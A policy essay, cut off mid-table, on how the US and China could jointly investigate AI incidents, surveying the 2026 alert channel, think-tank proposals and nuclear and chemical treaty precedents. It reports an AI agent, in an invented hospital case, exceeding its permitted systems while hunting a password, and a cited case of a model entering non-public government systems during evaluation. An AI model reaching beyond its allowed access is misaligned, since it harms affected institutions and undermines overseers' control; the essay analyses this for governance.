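# Joint fact-finding after AI incidents between rival states: what can be agreed in advance

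## What joint fact-finding is and what the US–China alert channel leaves out

Joint fact-finding is an inquiry that the parties to a dispute run together to settle what happened. Governments already do something like it after air crashes, when the country where an aircraft came down lets experts from the country that built it join the investigation. The United States and China have no public arrangement of this kind for artificial intelligence.

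An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. A joint fact-finding protocol is a set of rules, agreed by two states before any such event, for how they will together establish what happened. The rules cover which records each side provides, who examines them, how fast, and what follows if the examiners disagree. The states agree early because, once the harm is done, each government may have something to hide and someone to blame, and even a routine question, such as who keeps the logs, can sound like an accusation.

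In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an alert channel, a line for telling the other side that an AI incident has occurred. The channel does much less than a protocol would, and an invented case helps show the difference.

Suppose a hospital network in country B loses its pharmacy and admissions systems. Its engineers find an intruder that tries hundreds of approaches an hour and leaves working notes in fluent prose. They conclude that it is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. The traces point to a model from a company in country A, B's rival. Nobody in B knows why the agent is there. A logistics firm may have given it a routine job, and it may have gone outside the systems it was allowed to use while looking for a password. A criminal may have rented the model on a stolen account and be about to demand a ransom. Or one of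 A's intelligence services may have sent it. Unless A's intelligence services are responsible, A's government doesn't know why the agent is there either, because the model belongs to a company that has not yet investigated.

The accidental version is plausible. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia and the United States are allies, which presumably helped. Rivals might interpret the same event differently. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned that governments that already deeply mistrust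 each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Over that weekend the two governments might do any of five things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

*Alerting* is telling the other side that something has happened. The message can be one sentence long, and the other side doesn't have to answer. *Consulting* is the conversation that may follow. One side might ask whether the other can make its company shut the account down, whether it will hold off retaliating until Monday, or whether the incident came from its side. Each side can say what it likes without having to prove it.

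*Establishing facts* is the first step that requires proof. Investigators have to show which model and version was involved, whose account was running it, what instructions it was given, and which machines it reached in what order. *Attribution* is a finding about who is responsible, which draws on those facts but doesn't automatically follow from them. Investigators from both countries could agree that the order to break in came from a certain account, and that a certain person paid for the account, while their governments still disagreed about whether that person worked for A's intelligence service or whether A should have stopped them. *Claiming redress* covers whatever B then demands, such as compensation, an arrest, an apology or, in a bad case, a right to retaliate.

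Joint fact-finding only establishes facts, and that limit is most of its appeal. A's government might accept an inquiry into version numbers and timestamps, though it would never accept one into its own guilt. B would gain something even if the inquiry identified no culprit, because the case for retaliating is much weaker if the record shows that an agent strayed from an accounting job.

Alerting and consulting alone cannot establish whether A was responsible. A's officials will say "it wasn't us" whether A is innocent or guilty, so B learns very little from the denial unless it can check it against other evidence, which an alert channel does not supply.

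The line between fact and attribution is blurry. "Who typed the instruction?" is a technical question if the answer is an account number, but naming an army officer is an accusation. A protocol has to specify where fact-finding stops, and any limit the drafters choose will be inconvenient for one side in some future case.

### What an AI incident leaves behind

The most useful item in the hospital case would probably be the transcript, which records the inputs, outputs and tool use of one agent's run and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The transcript would show whether somebody asked the agent to break in or to reconcile an invoice. But a model's written reasoning can differ from what drove its behaviour, and a person who wants a break-in can describe it to the model as a security test.

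Investigators would also want to test the model themselves. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run it. With the weights, or a way to query the model without taking a copy, investigators could put the same agent in a similar situation and count how often it does the same thing. They would need the settings and tools of the original run, and the exact version of the model, because companies often adjust and replace their models. Even then, they could not expect an exact replay, because most models answer with some randomness.

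Compute records show which chips ran which jobs, when and for how long. Investigators can use them to place the agent in a particular data centre at ten past two in the morning, or to find a second copy that nobody had mentioned, but not to establish intent. Network logs list the connections between machines, with times and addresses. Investigators need them to link the run to the damage, in this case the odd transcript held by A's company to the pharmacy failure at B's hospital.

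Private companies hold most of this evidence. The developer has the weights and, if the customer used the developer's own service, usually the transcript. A cloud provider, perhaps in a third country, has the compute records. The hospital and its internet provider have the network logs. In the Australian episode, the public account of what the model did came from OpenAI. A government's promise to provide evidence therefore depends largely on its legal power to make the holders produce it. Evidence is even harder to get when a model's weights are openly released, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer may then have no record of the run, and the only transcript, if one exists, is held by whoever launched the agent.

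### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in May 2024, under President Biden, and then none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents. The two sides seem to have understood the 2024 dialogue differently. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated it as a matter of national security and technology governance, while China saw it more as one pillar of a steadier relationship, like past climate talks.

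Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI, as Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). The talks took place in September. Beforehand, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described them as the first official bilateral discussions devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, however, said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the economic and trade consultation mechanism, at the eighth round of trade talks, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

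At those talks, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national-security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own text. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprinted the key sentences of both texts side by side.

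| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

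Both governments wrote that they had agreed "to establish" the alert channel, which is a statement of intent. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon wrote in a post quoted by Stan that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A bilateral protocol for investigating incidents is not global governance in any obvious sense, so his objection may not apply to it. Still, an inquiry with the power to demand an American company's records would have to overcome opposition from officials who share his view.

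Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. The direct channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes observed that China's public summary from September did not list model testing or human control as topics.

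Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone posted as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "always under human control", and Trump named "super intelligence" and farm products as areas for more cooperation. The account doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Washington tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI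 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account doesn't include that commitment, and according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how it would work.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for it two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have served as the exchange. But none of these accounts of Shenzhen describes a session of the dialogue or a rule for the channel. The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expected a fourth meeting between the two presidents.

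### What the public texts leave open

The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House says both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The natural reading is that the two terms mean the same thing, because Trump uses the new one simply to replace the old one. However, researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, and in that sense the American text would probably not cover the agent in the hospital. The difference is likely to stay harmless as long as both sides want to talk. But an official who wanted to avoid talks could reply that a mid-sized model doing somebody's accounts is not super intelligence. Adding a one-line definition would prevent this.

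The trigger for an alert is harder to define. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House text does not define an incident, and neither government's September wording includes the earlier American idea of limiting alerts to national-security threats. Leaving out that limit may be for the best, because whether a failed hospital network is a threat to national security depends largely on whether somebody meant it to fail, which B does not know on the Friday night.

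Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a nation's own models seems to put the duty to warn on A, whose government is the one that does not know what happened. B can presumably use the line as well, but nothing public obliges A to reply. It is also unclear whether a model counts as A's because a company there built it, because it was running there, or because the state controls it. For an openly released model, these criteria could point to three different countries.

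Neither government has said publicly which office will staff the AI channel. The Treasury led the September talks for the United States, but the security agencies led in 2024. China's commerce ministry counts the dialogue as part of trade consultations, and the armed forces are to have their own crisis arrangement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned in July that, without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' endorsement would yield "a channel rather than a process". The only public description of the channel's speed is Bessent's "promptly", with no number of hours.

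The largest gap in what the two governments have made public concerns what happens after an alert, though they may have settled more in private. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one, so they could misread a technical event as an attack. In the hospital case, B's message might reach the right desk in A within the hour, but no published rule would require A to have the company save the transcript, to let anyone from B see it, or to say whether it exists.

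## What has been proposed and how far each proposal goes

Researchers outside government have published about a dozen ideas for how the two countries should handle AI incidents. Most would improve how one country alerts the other. One draft treaty goes much further and would put inspectors in data centres. Hardly anyone has written rules for the stage in between, when B has heard A's explanation and wants to know whether it is true.

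### What an alert should contain

The most detailed plan for a channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by IAPS researchers Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh soon after the Beijing summit of May 2026, provisionally recommends a voluntary line between civilian agencies. The State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Officials would also use the line for routine exchanges, to keep it in working order.

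Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing lines are too slow for this job and that the people on them lack the expertise. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, for instance, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The channel they propose would have three tiers governing when and how officials use it, but the post does not define them. The post limits the channel to technical facts, calling it "not a venue for attribution", and says that clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state should be handled elsewhere.

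These limits make the channel easier to accept, and they would suit the hospital case at first, because B doesn't yet know who is behind the agent. But if B's government publicly blamed A's intelligence service, the incident might fall outside the channel, and B would lose a source of technical information just when it needed to test its accusation. B would not lose much if A was guilty, but an innocent A would lose a good way of showing its innocence.

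Several other proposals come from Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held such talks on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, an American participant, wrote in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks are attractive because experts can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". That deniability also means no government has to adopt the results.

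Qi Haotian of Peking University, who has written for that dialogue, proposes a narrow task for a military AI channel in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The two sides would use the channel to check whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave blame for later. They would exchange a minimal template covering the time window, the affected sector, signs of a faked origin, the steps taken to contain the spread, and each side's preliminary confidence in attribution.

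Elmgren and Koh would presumably remove the confidence rating. One argument for keeping it is that B's officials will form a view over the weekend anyway, and A might prefer "we think it's somewhat likely that this was you" to silence. But a rating given on the first night will often be wrong, and a government that has put one in writing may find it awkward to withdraw.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline instead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. On the Friday night, A could probably say honestly only that the operation was still under investigation. Neither government has endorsed the idea.

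The only one of these alert proposals to set numerical thresholds is *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an unsigned and undated brief that still calls CAISI by its old name, the US AI Safety Institute. It asks governments to report an incident within 48 hours if an AI system causes any one of three things:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses of more than $200,000
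- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

The hospital would meet the infrastructure test on the first evening. The report would include a model card (the developer's description of a model and its limits), the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, a summary of the impact, and follow-up measures.

B knows about the outage and A can find out about the model, but the brief doesn't say which of them has to write this report. It also counts the 48 hours from the incident, so the deadline may pass before anyone notices that an AI system was involved. None of the five items is raw evidence, so if A wrote that an agent had exceeded its permissions and that the company had closed the account, B would have no way to check.

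The brief predicts that reporting will work best if it is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, so that nobody has to fear the consequences of admitting an incident. That is a sensible way to get honest reports, but confidentiality can be a problem in a dispute between rivals. If B's newspapers are already calling the outage an attack, B's government may need something it can show them, and it can't show them a confidential report.

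In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, comes closest to asking for raw evidence. Chan suggests that the United States and China share information about criminals and terrorists who try to misuse AI models, including examples of their prompts and the models' outputs. Chan also wants an emergency line for clarifying the source of an attack that a third party has disguised as the other country's work. The sharing would cover only non-state actors, and A would not have to send the hospital transcript. Still, two agencies that had exchanged such excerpts for a year would have a format for the material and people who knew how to read it.

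### Who would review an incident afterwards

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, IAPS, September 2026) goes a step beyond the alert. It recommends a standing body with four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up procedures for notifying the other side of incidents, and "post-incident consultation and review". A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials and representatives of industry and cybersecurity, on both the civilian and the military side.

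Of the bilateral proposals, the review comes closest to joint fact-finding by name. The institute's summary doesn't describe what the reviewers would receive or produce. Godek and Elmgren adapted the body from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, so a review would probably be a meeting at which each side presents its own account. A would bring a summary of its company's investigation, and B would bring the hospital's. The two sides might clear up a good deal that way, for example by noticing that their clocks don't match, but B would still be taking A's account on trust.

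The 48-hour brief assigns the review to a joint working group of developers from both countries. Developers understand the models better than almost anyone, but they also compete with one another. Rivals could review the report from the company whose agent got into the hospital, or that company could sit on the working group itself. The brief has no rule for either case.

Xiao, whose article on building AI safety despite distrust appeared shortly before the September talks, also wants a joint technical working group, but it would meet regularly to compare experience with new models rather than to review a particular incident. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which people in companies and universities know the most about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Asia Society found the same gap inside both bureaucracies. In the United States, at least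 nine offices, from CAISI to the National Security Agency, have some part in the work, and none is clearly responsible for evaluating models.

Even willing experts might hesitate to join a review. Xiao asks for meetings in third countries or online, and for some assurance that researchers who take part in good faith won't have trouble with travel or academic exchanges later. Members of an inquiry into a real incident would need that assurance more than seminar participants do, because they might have to report unwelcome findings to their own government.

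Proposals not specific to the United States and China deal more directly with investigation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, calls for investigation procedures that work across borders even where laws differ. Investigators should be able to trace an event to whoever was responsible for the model, the hardware, the integration and later modifications. Countries would describe the system and the event in shared formats, while keeping control over access to personal data and security-sensitive evidence. These are good principles, but somebody would still have to turn them into rules.

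The Future Society's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) sets out six pillars of a system through which governments, multilateral bodies and AI companies would jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), one of its recommendations concerns laws that provide access to incident data. A's government would probably need such a law before it could promise B the company's transcript. Elmgren and Koh concede that reporting systems inside both countries are underdeveloped, but would set up the channel anyway because they think waiting for mature systems could take too long.

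The London think tank Chatham House suggests that governments draft crisis frameworks now and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty for a later phase, when the text enters into force. It adds that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for states to agree. Drafting early is a good idea and takes little effort. For joint fact-finding, though, much of the difficulty lies in the postponed questions. Whether state B's engineers may inspect a company in state A is a question about sovereignty, and a draft that left it open would not help B much when an incident happened.

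### Inspectors in data centres

The most intrusive proposal is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that AI much smarter than humans would plausibly lead to human extinction, and the treaty would halt work towards such systems. Its inspectors would therefore look for forbidden development rather than the causes of accidents.

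The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it again would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

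At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The treaty would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, an arms-control term for inspections that a party can demand at short notice at a place it suspects. A US–China Executive Council would govern the arrangement, and other states could join later.

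In the hospital case, inspectors with these powers could collect the compute records, but they would still need the transcript to learn what anyone had asked the agent to do.

To deal with mistrust, the treaty also supports separate American and Chinese verification, so that each government can satisfy itself. That works well enough if each side only has to decide whether to stay in the treaty. It would cause problems for a joint inquiry, because separate inspections after an incident could leave the governments with different accounts of what happened.

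Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. They present the treaty as an end goal to be reached in stages. Parts of it could be useful in a much smaller agreement, especially the idea of knowing where the chips are before anyone needs to ask.

### The case for asking for less

Some American analysts think even a modest negotiated mechanism is too much for now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical specialists from the two governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. The two sides would not trade concessions or negotiate over export controls, Chinese access to American models or pressure on China's open-source policy. MacCarthy and Schonander think one cannot reasonably expect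 the next phase to produce a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines, an idea they attribute to the analyst Paul Triolo.

MacCarthy and Schonander reason that bargaining needs trust that the two sides don't have, and that each side can adopt a good safety practice for its own reasons. This makes sense for testing methods, because a side that learns a better way to test its models gains whether or not the other adopts it too. Evidence after an incident is different, because a side would open its records mainly in the expectation that the other will do the same next time. A protocol for sharing that evidence therefore has to be some kind of bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander do allow that the two sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens, which would be a simple alert channel.

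Technical exchanges would also make a later inquiry easier. Suppose A's and B's engineers run the same test on the hospital agent and get different results. If they have never discussed how to run such tests, each team can blame the other's method. Discussing methods beforehand would prevent some of these disputes.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is more sceptical and advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. It argues that an AI research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it, so the honest party accepts constraints while the cheat gains an edge. This is a serious objection to the superintelligence treaty, but it has less force against a fact-finding protocol, which would not limit what anyone builds. A party could still cheat to its advantage by hiding or altering records, but the honest side would have given up some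 secrets without falling behind in AI development.

A small poll in Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that experience of government talks with China lowers expectations of them. The paper asked thirteen experts to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and the other six worked on Track II talks or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

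A sample of thirteen people, drawn largely from one former diplomat's contacts, doesn't prove much. But the former officials have sat through meetings that made no progress, so their pessimism deserves some weight. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term but recommends that the governments talk directly about incidents they have observed and what they learned from them. Discussing past incidents, after tempers have cooled, might be the least threatening way to practise for a new one.

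### What Chinese scholars ask for

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the conditions for cooperation that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out in May 2026. The most important condition for a protocol is reciprocity. Cai supports exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defined alone. Cai also wants to limit cooperation to high-risk matters, such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and loss of control over autonomous systems, and to keep AI governance from becoming a closed club of a few technological powers.

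Identical duties would not burden the two sides equally. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source. American investigators can often download a Chinese model and test it without asking anyone, but Chinese investigators would need an American company's help to examine one of its closed models. A rule that both sides must provide access to the model would therefore burden American companies more. A rule about transcripts could be uneven in a different way, because the developer of an open model may have none to hand over. The drafters would have to decide whether reciprocity means the same duties or roughly equal burdens.

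Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have made fairly specific proposals for better communication about incidents. Xiao would begin with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and make the arrangement more formal over time. Sun Chenghao said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two governments could name the departments responsible, clarify which incidents require notification, and have officials meet regularly with technical experts. Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

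These measures would strengthen the alert but would not let either country's experts inspect the other's evidence. Qi goes a little further and says the two countries could perhaps share some testing practices and safety information about algorithms in a limited way in the future. These scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, but an American negotiator would be unwise to expect it to start from a more generous position.

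### What nobody has drafted

The table scores the proposals for US-China arrangements on six points that a joint fact-finding protocol would have to settle. A 2 means the proposal contains something an official could apply largely as written. A 1 means it mentions the point but gives no usable rule, and a 0 means it doesn't mention the point.

| Proposal | Evidence | Model access | Compute records | Experts | Timetable | Disputes |
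|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh: civilian channel | 1 (technical facts) | 0 | 0 | 1 (host agencies) | 1 (speed, no deadline) | 0 |
| Godek and Elmgren: standing dialogue, in summary | 1 (information sharing) | 0 | 0 | 1 (officials and industry) | 0 | 1 (review after an incident) |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | 2 (five-item report) | 0 | 0 | 1 (developers from both sides) | 2 (48 hours) | 1 (joint review) |
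| Xiao and colleagues: Qi's template | 2 (five items) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 ("quickly") | 0 |
| AsiaOne: Jiang's military hotline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chan: sharing on misuse | 1 (prompts and outputs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Xiao: contact points and working group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (regular meetings) | 0 | 0 |
| MacCarthy and Schonander: technical exchange | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (agency specialists) | 0 | 0 |
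| Scher and colleagues: treaty, in outline | 1 (inspections, interviews) | 0 | 2 (chip monitoring) | 1 (inspectors) | 1 (challenge inspections) | 1 (Executive Council) |

A proposal with a different purpose, such as a hotline, can be worth having even if it scores low or even zero here.

The proposals cover model access least. None has terms for letting the other side's investigators query a model or examine its weights after an incident. Only the treaty covers compute records, which it would use to catch forbidden training. Both scores of 2 for evidence are for short summaries that the reporting government writes itself, with no duty to preserve the records behind them.

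The proposals cover disputes hardly any better. Two provide for some kind of joint review, and the treaty has a council, but none has a published rule for what happens when A's experts and B's experts disagree about the same log. No one has set a deadline for any step after the first report either. In the hospital case, A could send the five-item report on the second day, answer every call, and still let its company delete the transcript on the third day.

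## Deciding when an inquiry starts and what it may ask

The drafters first have to decide what triggers an inquiry. The trigger could be a fixed level of harm, a request from one side, or the agreement of both.

A fixed threshold seems fairest because neither state has to accuse the other, but the available figures differ widely. The brief that proposed 48-hour reporting would count any incident that costs more than $200,000. California's law on the most powerful AI models addresses risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The lower threshold would include many ordinary outages, and the harm at the hospital in country B might never reach the higher one.

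Any figure would also start arguments. If a patient dies because a nurse couldn't see an allergy record, B will count the death and A will ask how ill the patient already was. They may also disagree about whether a hospital lost its pharmacy service if staff kept it going on paper. B holds all these numbers, and A can't check them without something like the inquiry they are supposed to trigger. Careful wording prevents some disputes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, doesn't count a fall in share value as damage. Hours of lost service are probably the easiest measure to agree on, because the machines usually record when they stopped.

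A threshold based on harm also excludes near misses. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that 36 experts from 12 countries, meeting in London in December 2025, did not settle whether near misses count as incidents or whether deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed does. The question of misuse would decide whether a criminal's use of a rented agent qualifies.

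If either side could start an inquiry on request, the numbers would matter less, but B could ask every month and use the inquiries to learn how A's companies work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a council of member states can stop a frivolous challenge inspection by a three-quarters vote. Two rivals have no such council, but they could cap the number of open requests and make the requesting side hand over its own evidence first. B would then have to submit the hospital's network logs, which it might be unwilling to do if it only wanted to learn about A's companies.

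The easiest rule to agree on is that an inquiry starts only if both states consent, which gives each a veto. The joint study of the origins of COVID-19 by the World Health Organization and China depended on such consent. State A would refuse an inquiry if it were guilty, but it might also refuse if it were innocent and its company feared exposing trade secrets, so state B would learn little from a refusal. Two governments can already investigate by mutual consent without a protocol.

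Combining two triggers, suspicion and harm, seems best. Either side could demand written answers on reasonable suspicion, but a full joint inquiry would also require a simple minimum of harm, such as a death or several hours without a critical service. The two sides would then argue about numbers later, when both know more.

### The trouble with leaving out hostile acts

Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state out of their alert channel. That is tolerable for an alert, but a protocol that excluded the work of intelligence services would make an inquiry circular, because investigators would have to know whether such a service was responsible before they could begin. They would need the same logs to tell whether the hospital's agent had strayed or whether a criminal or an intelligence service had sent it.

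The exclusion would also let either government avoid an inquiry. Officials in B could prevent one by publicly blaming A's intelligence service. If that service really had sent the agent, A could wait for the accusation and then reply that the protocol no longer covered the matter.

Limiting the questions an inquiry may ask makes more sense than limiting the events it may examine. The inquiry could take up any AI incident, hostile or not, as long as it only established technical facts and left attribution to the governments. The drafters could still exclude incidents that nobody disputes were hostile, for example when the two countries are at war or one has claimed responsibility.

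This doesn't remove the difficulty, because if A's intelligence service did send the agent, the technical facts might expose it, and A would know that when deciding whether to cooperate. But to withhold those facts, A would have to refuse a question about a particular log file, and that refusal is harder to defend in public than a disagreement about definitions.

The process would then run in stages. B sends an alert and then a written request for clarification, which A has to answer by a deadline. If the answer doesn't settle the matter and the harm passes the agreed minimum, a joint team investigates a list of technical questions that both governments accepted beforehand. Most incidents should end with the written answer, which takes few resources and doesn't bring foreign experts into anybody's data centre. Existing treaties contain usable wording for the alert and the request.

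### How two treaties word their triggers

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and the Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to it. A state must give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for this. States may also report lesser accidents.

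The state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It then sends details as it gets them, including the "assumed or established cause". An affected state can ask for more information or for consultations, and the notifying state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Both sides keep a contact point available at all hours.

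Two of the Convention's phrases would be worth borrowing for AI. "Assumed or established" would let A give a provisional explanation over the weekend and correct it on Tuesday without appearing to have lied. The Convention also covers the activities of people and companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control", which would make A answerable for reporting on a private developer. That wording would not settle the case of an openly released model running in a third country.

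The nuclear wording also suits AI less well because an affected state is less able to check the other's judgment. The state where a nuclear accident happened judges whether it is significant abroad, but its neighbours can measure fallout themselves and object. B can detect an intruder in its hospital, but it cannot see the transcript in A, and the Convention gives it no right to inspect anything.

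A dispute about the Convention can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if the parties can't settle it within a year, but states may opt out. The United States did so when it ratified in 1988, according to the United Nations' treaty record (1988), and China did so when it signed, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Both accepted a duty to notify but refused to let outsiders rule on whether they had met it. They would probably also reject an AI agreement that needed a judge to decide whether an incident triggers an inquiry.

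Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, headed "Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding", has a much lower trigger. A member can request clarification of anything that makes it doubt another member's compliance, or of a related matter that "may be considered ambiguous". The other state must reply within ten days with enough information to answer the concern and an explanation of how that information resolves the matter. The duty to explain would be useful in an AI protocol because it would stop A from sending thousands of pages of logs and leaving B to find the relevant line.

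A member can also send its request through the treaty's Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward it. The state that receives the request then has ten days to reply, and the council has another 24 hours to pass the reply back. If the requesting state finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for further clarification, and the council may have a group of experts examine the available data and write a factual report. A state whose doubts remain after 60 days can request a special session of all the members.

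An AI protocol would need two changes to the chemical weapons procedure. That procedure covers suspected violations of a ban, but the United States and China have not agreed to ban stray agents, so B's request would have to concern an unexplained incident. There would also be no council to advance the case, so the protocol would have to let the joint inquiry begin without a further vote or invitation if B stated in writing why A's reply was inadequate and the incident passed the minimum level of harm.

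### What A's government would know within ten days

Suppose A is the United States. Its government could answer B only if it had heard from the developer. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The duties to report come from California, New York and Illinois, the three states covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

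| State | Usual deadline for the developer | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours | since January 2026 |
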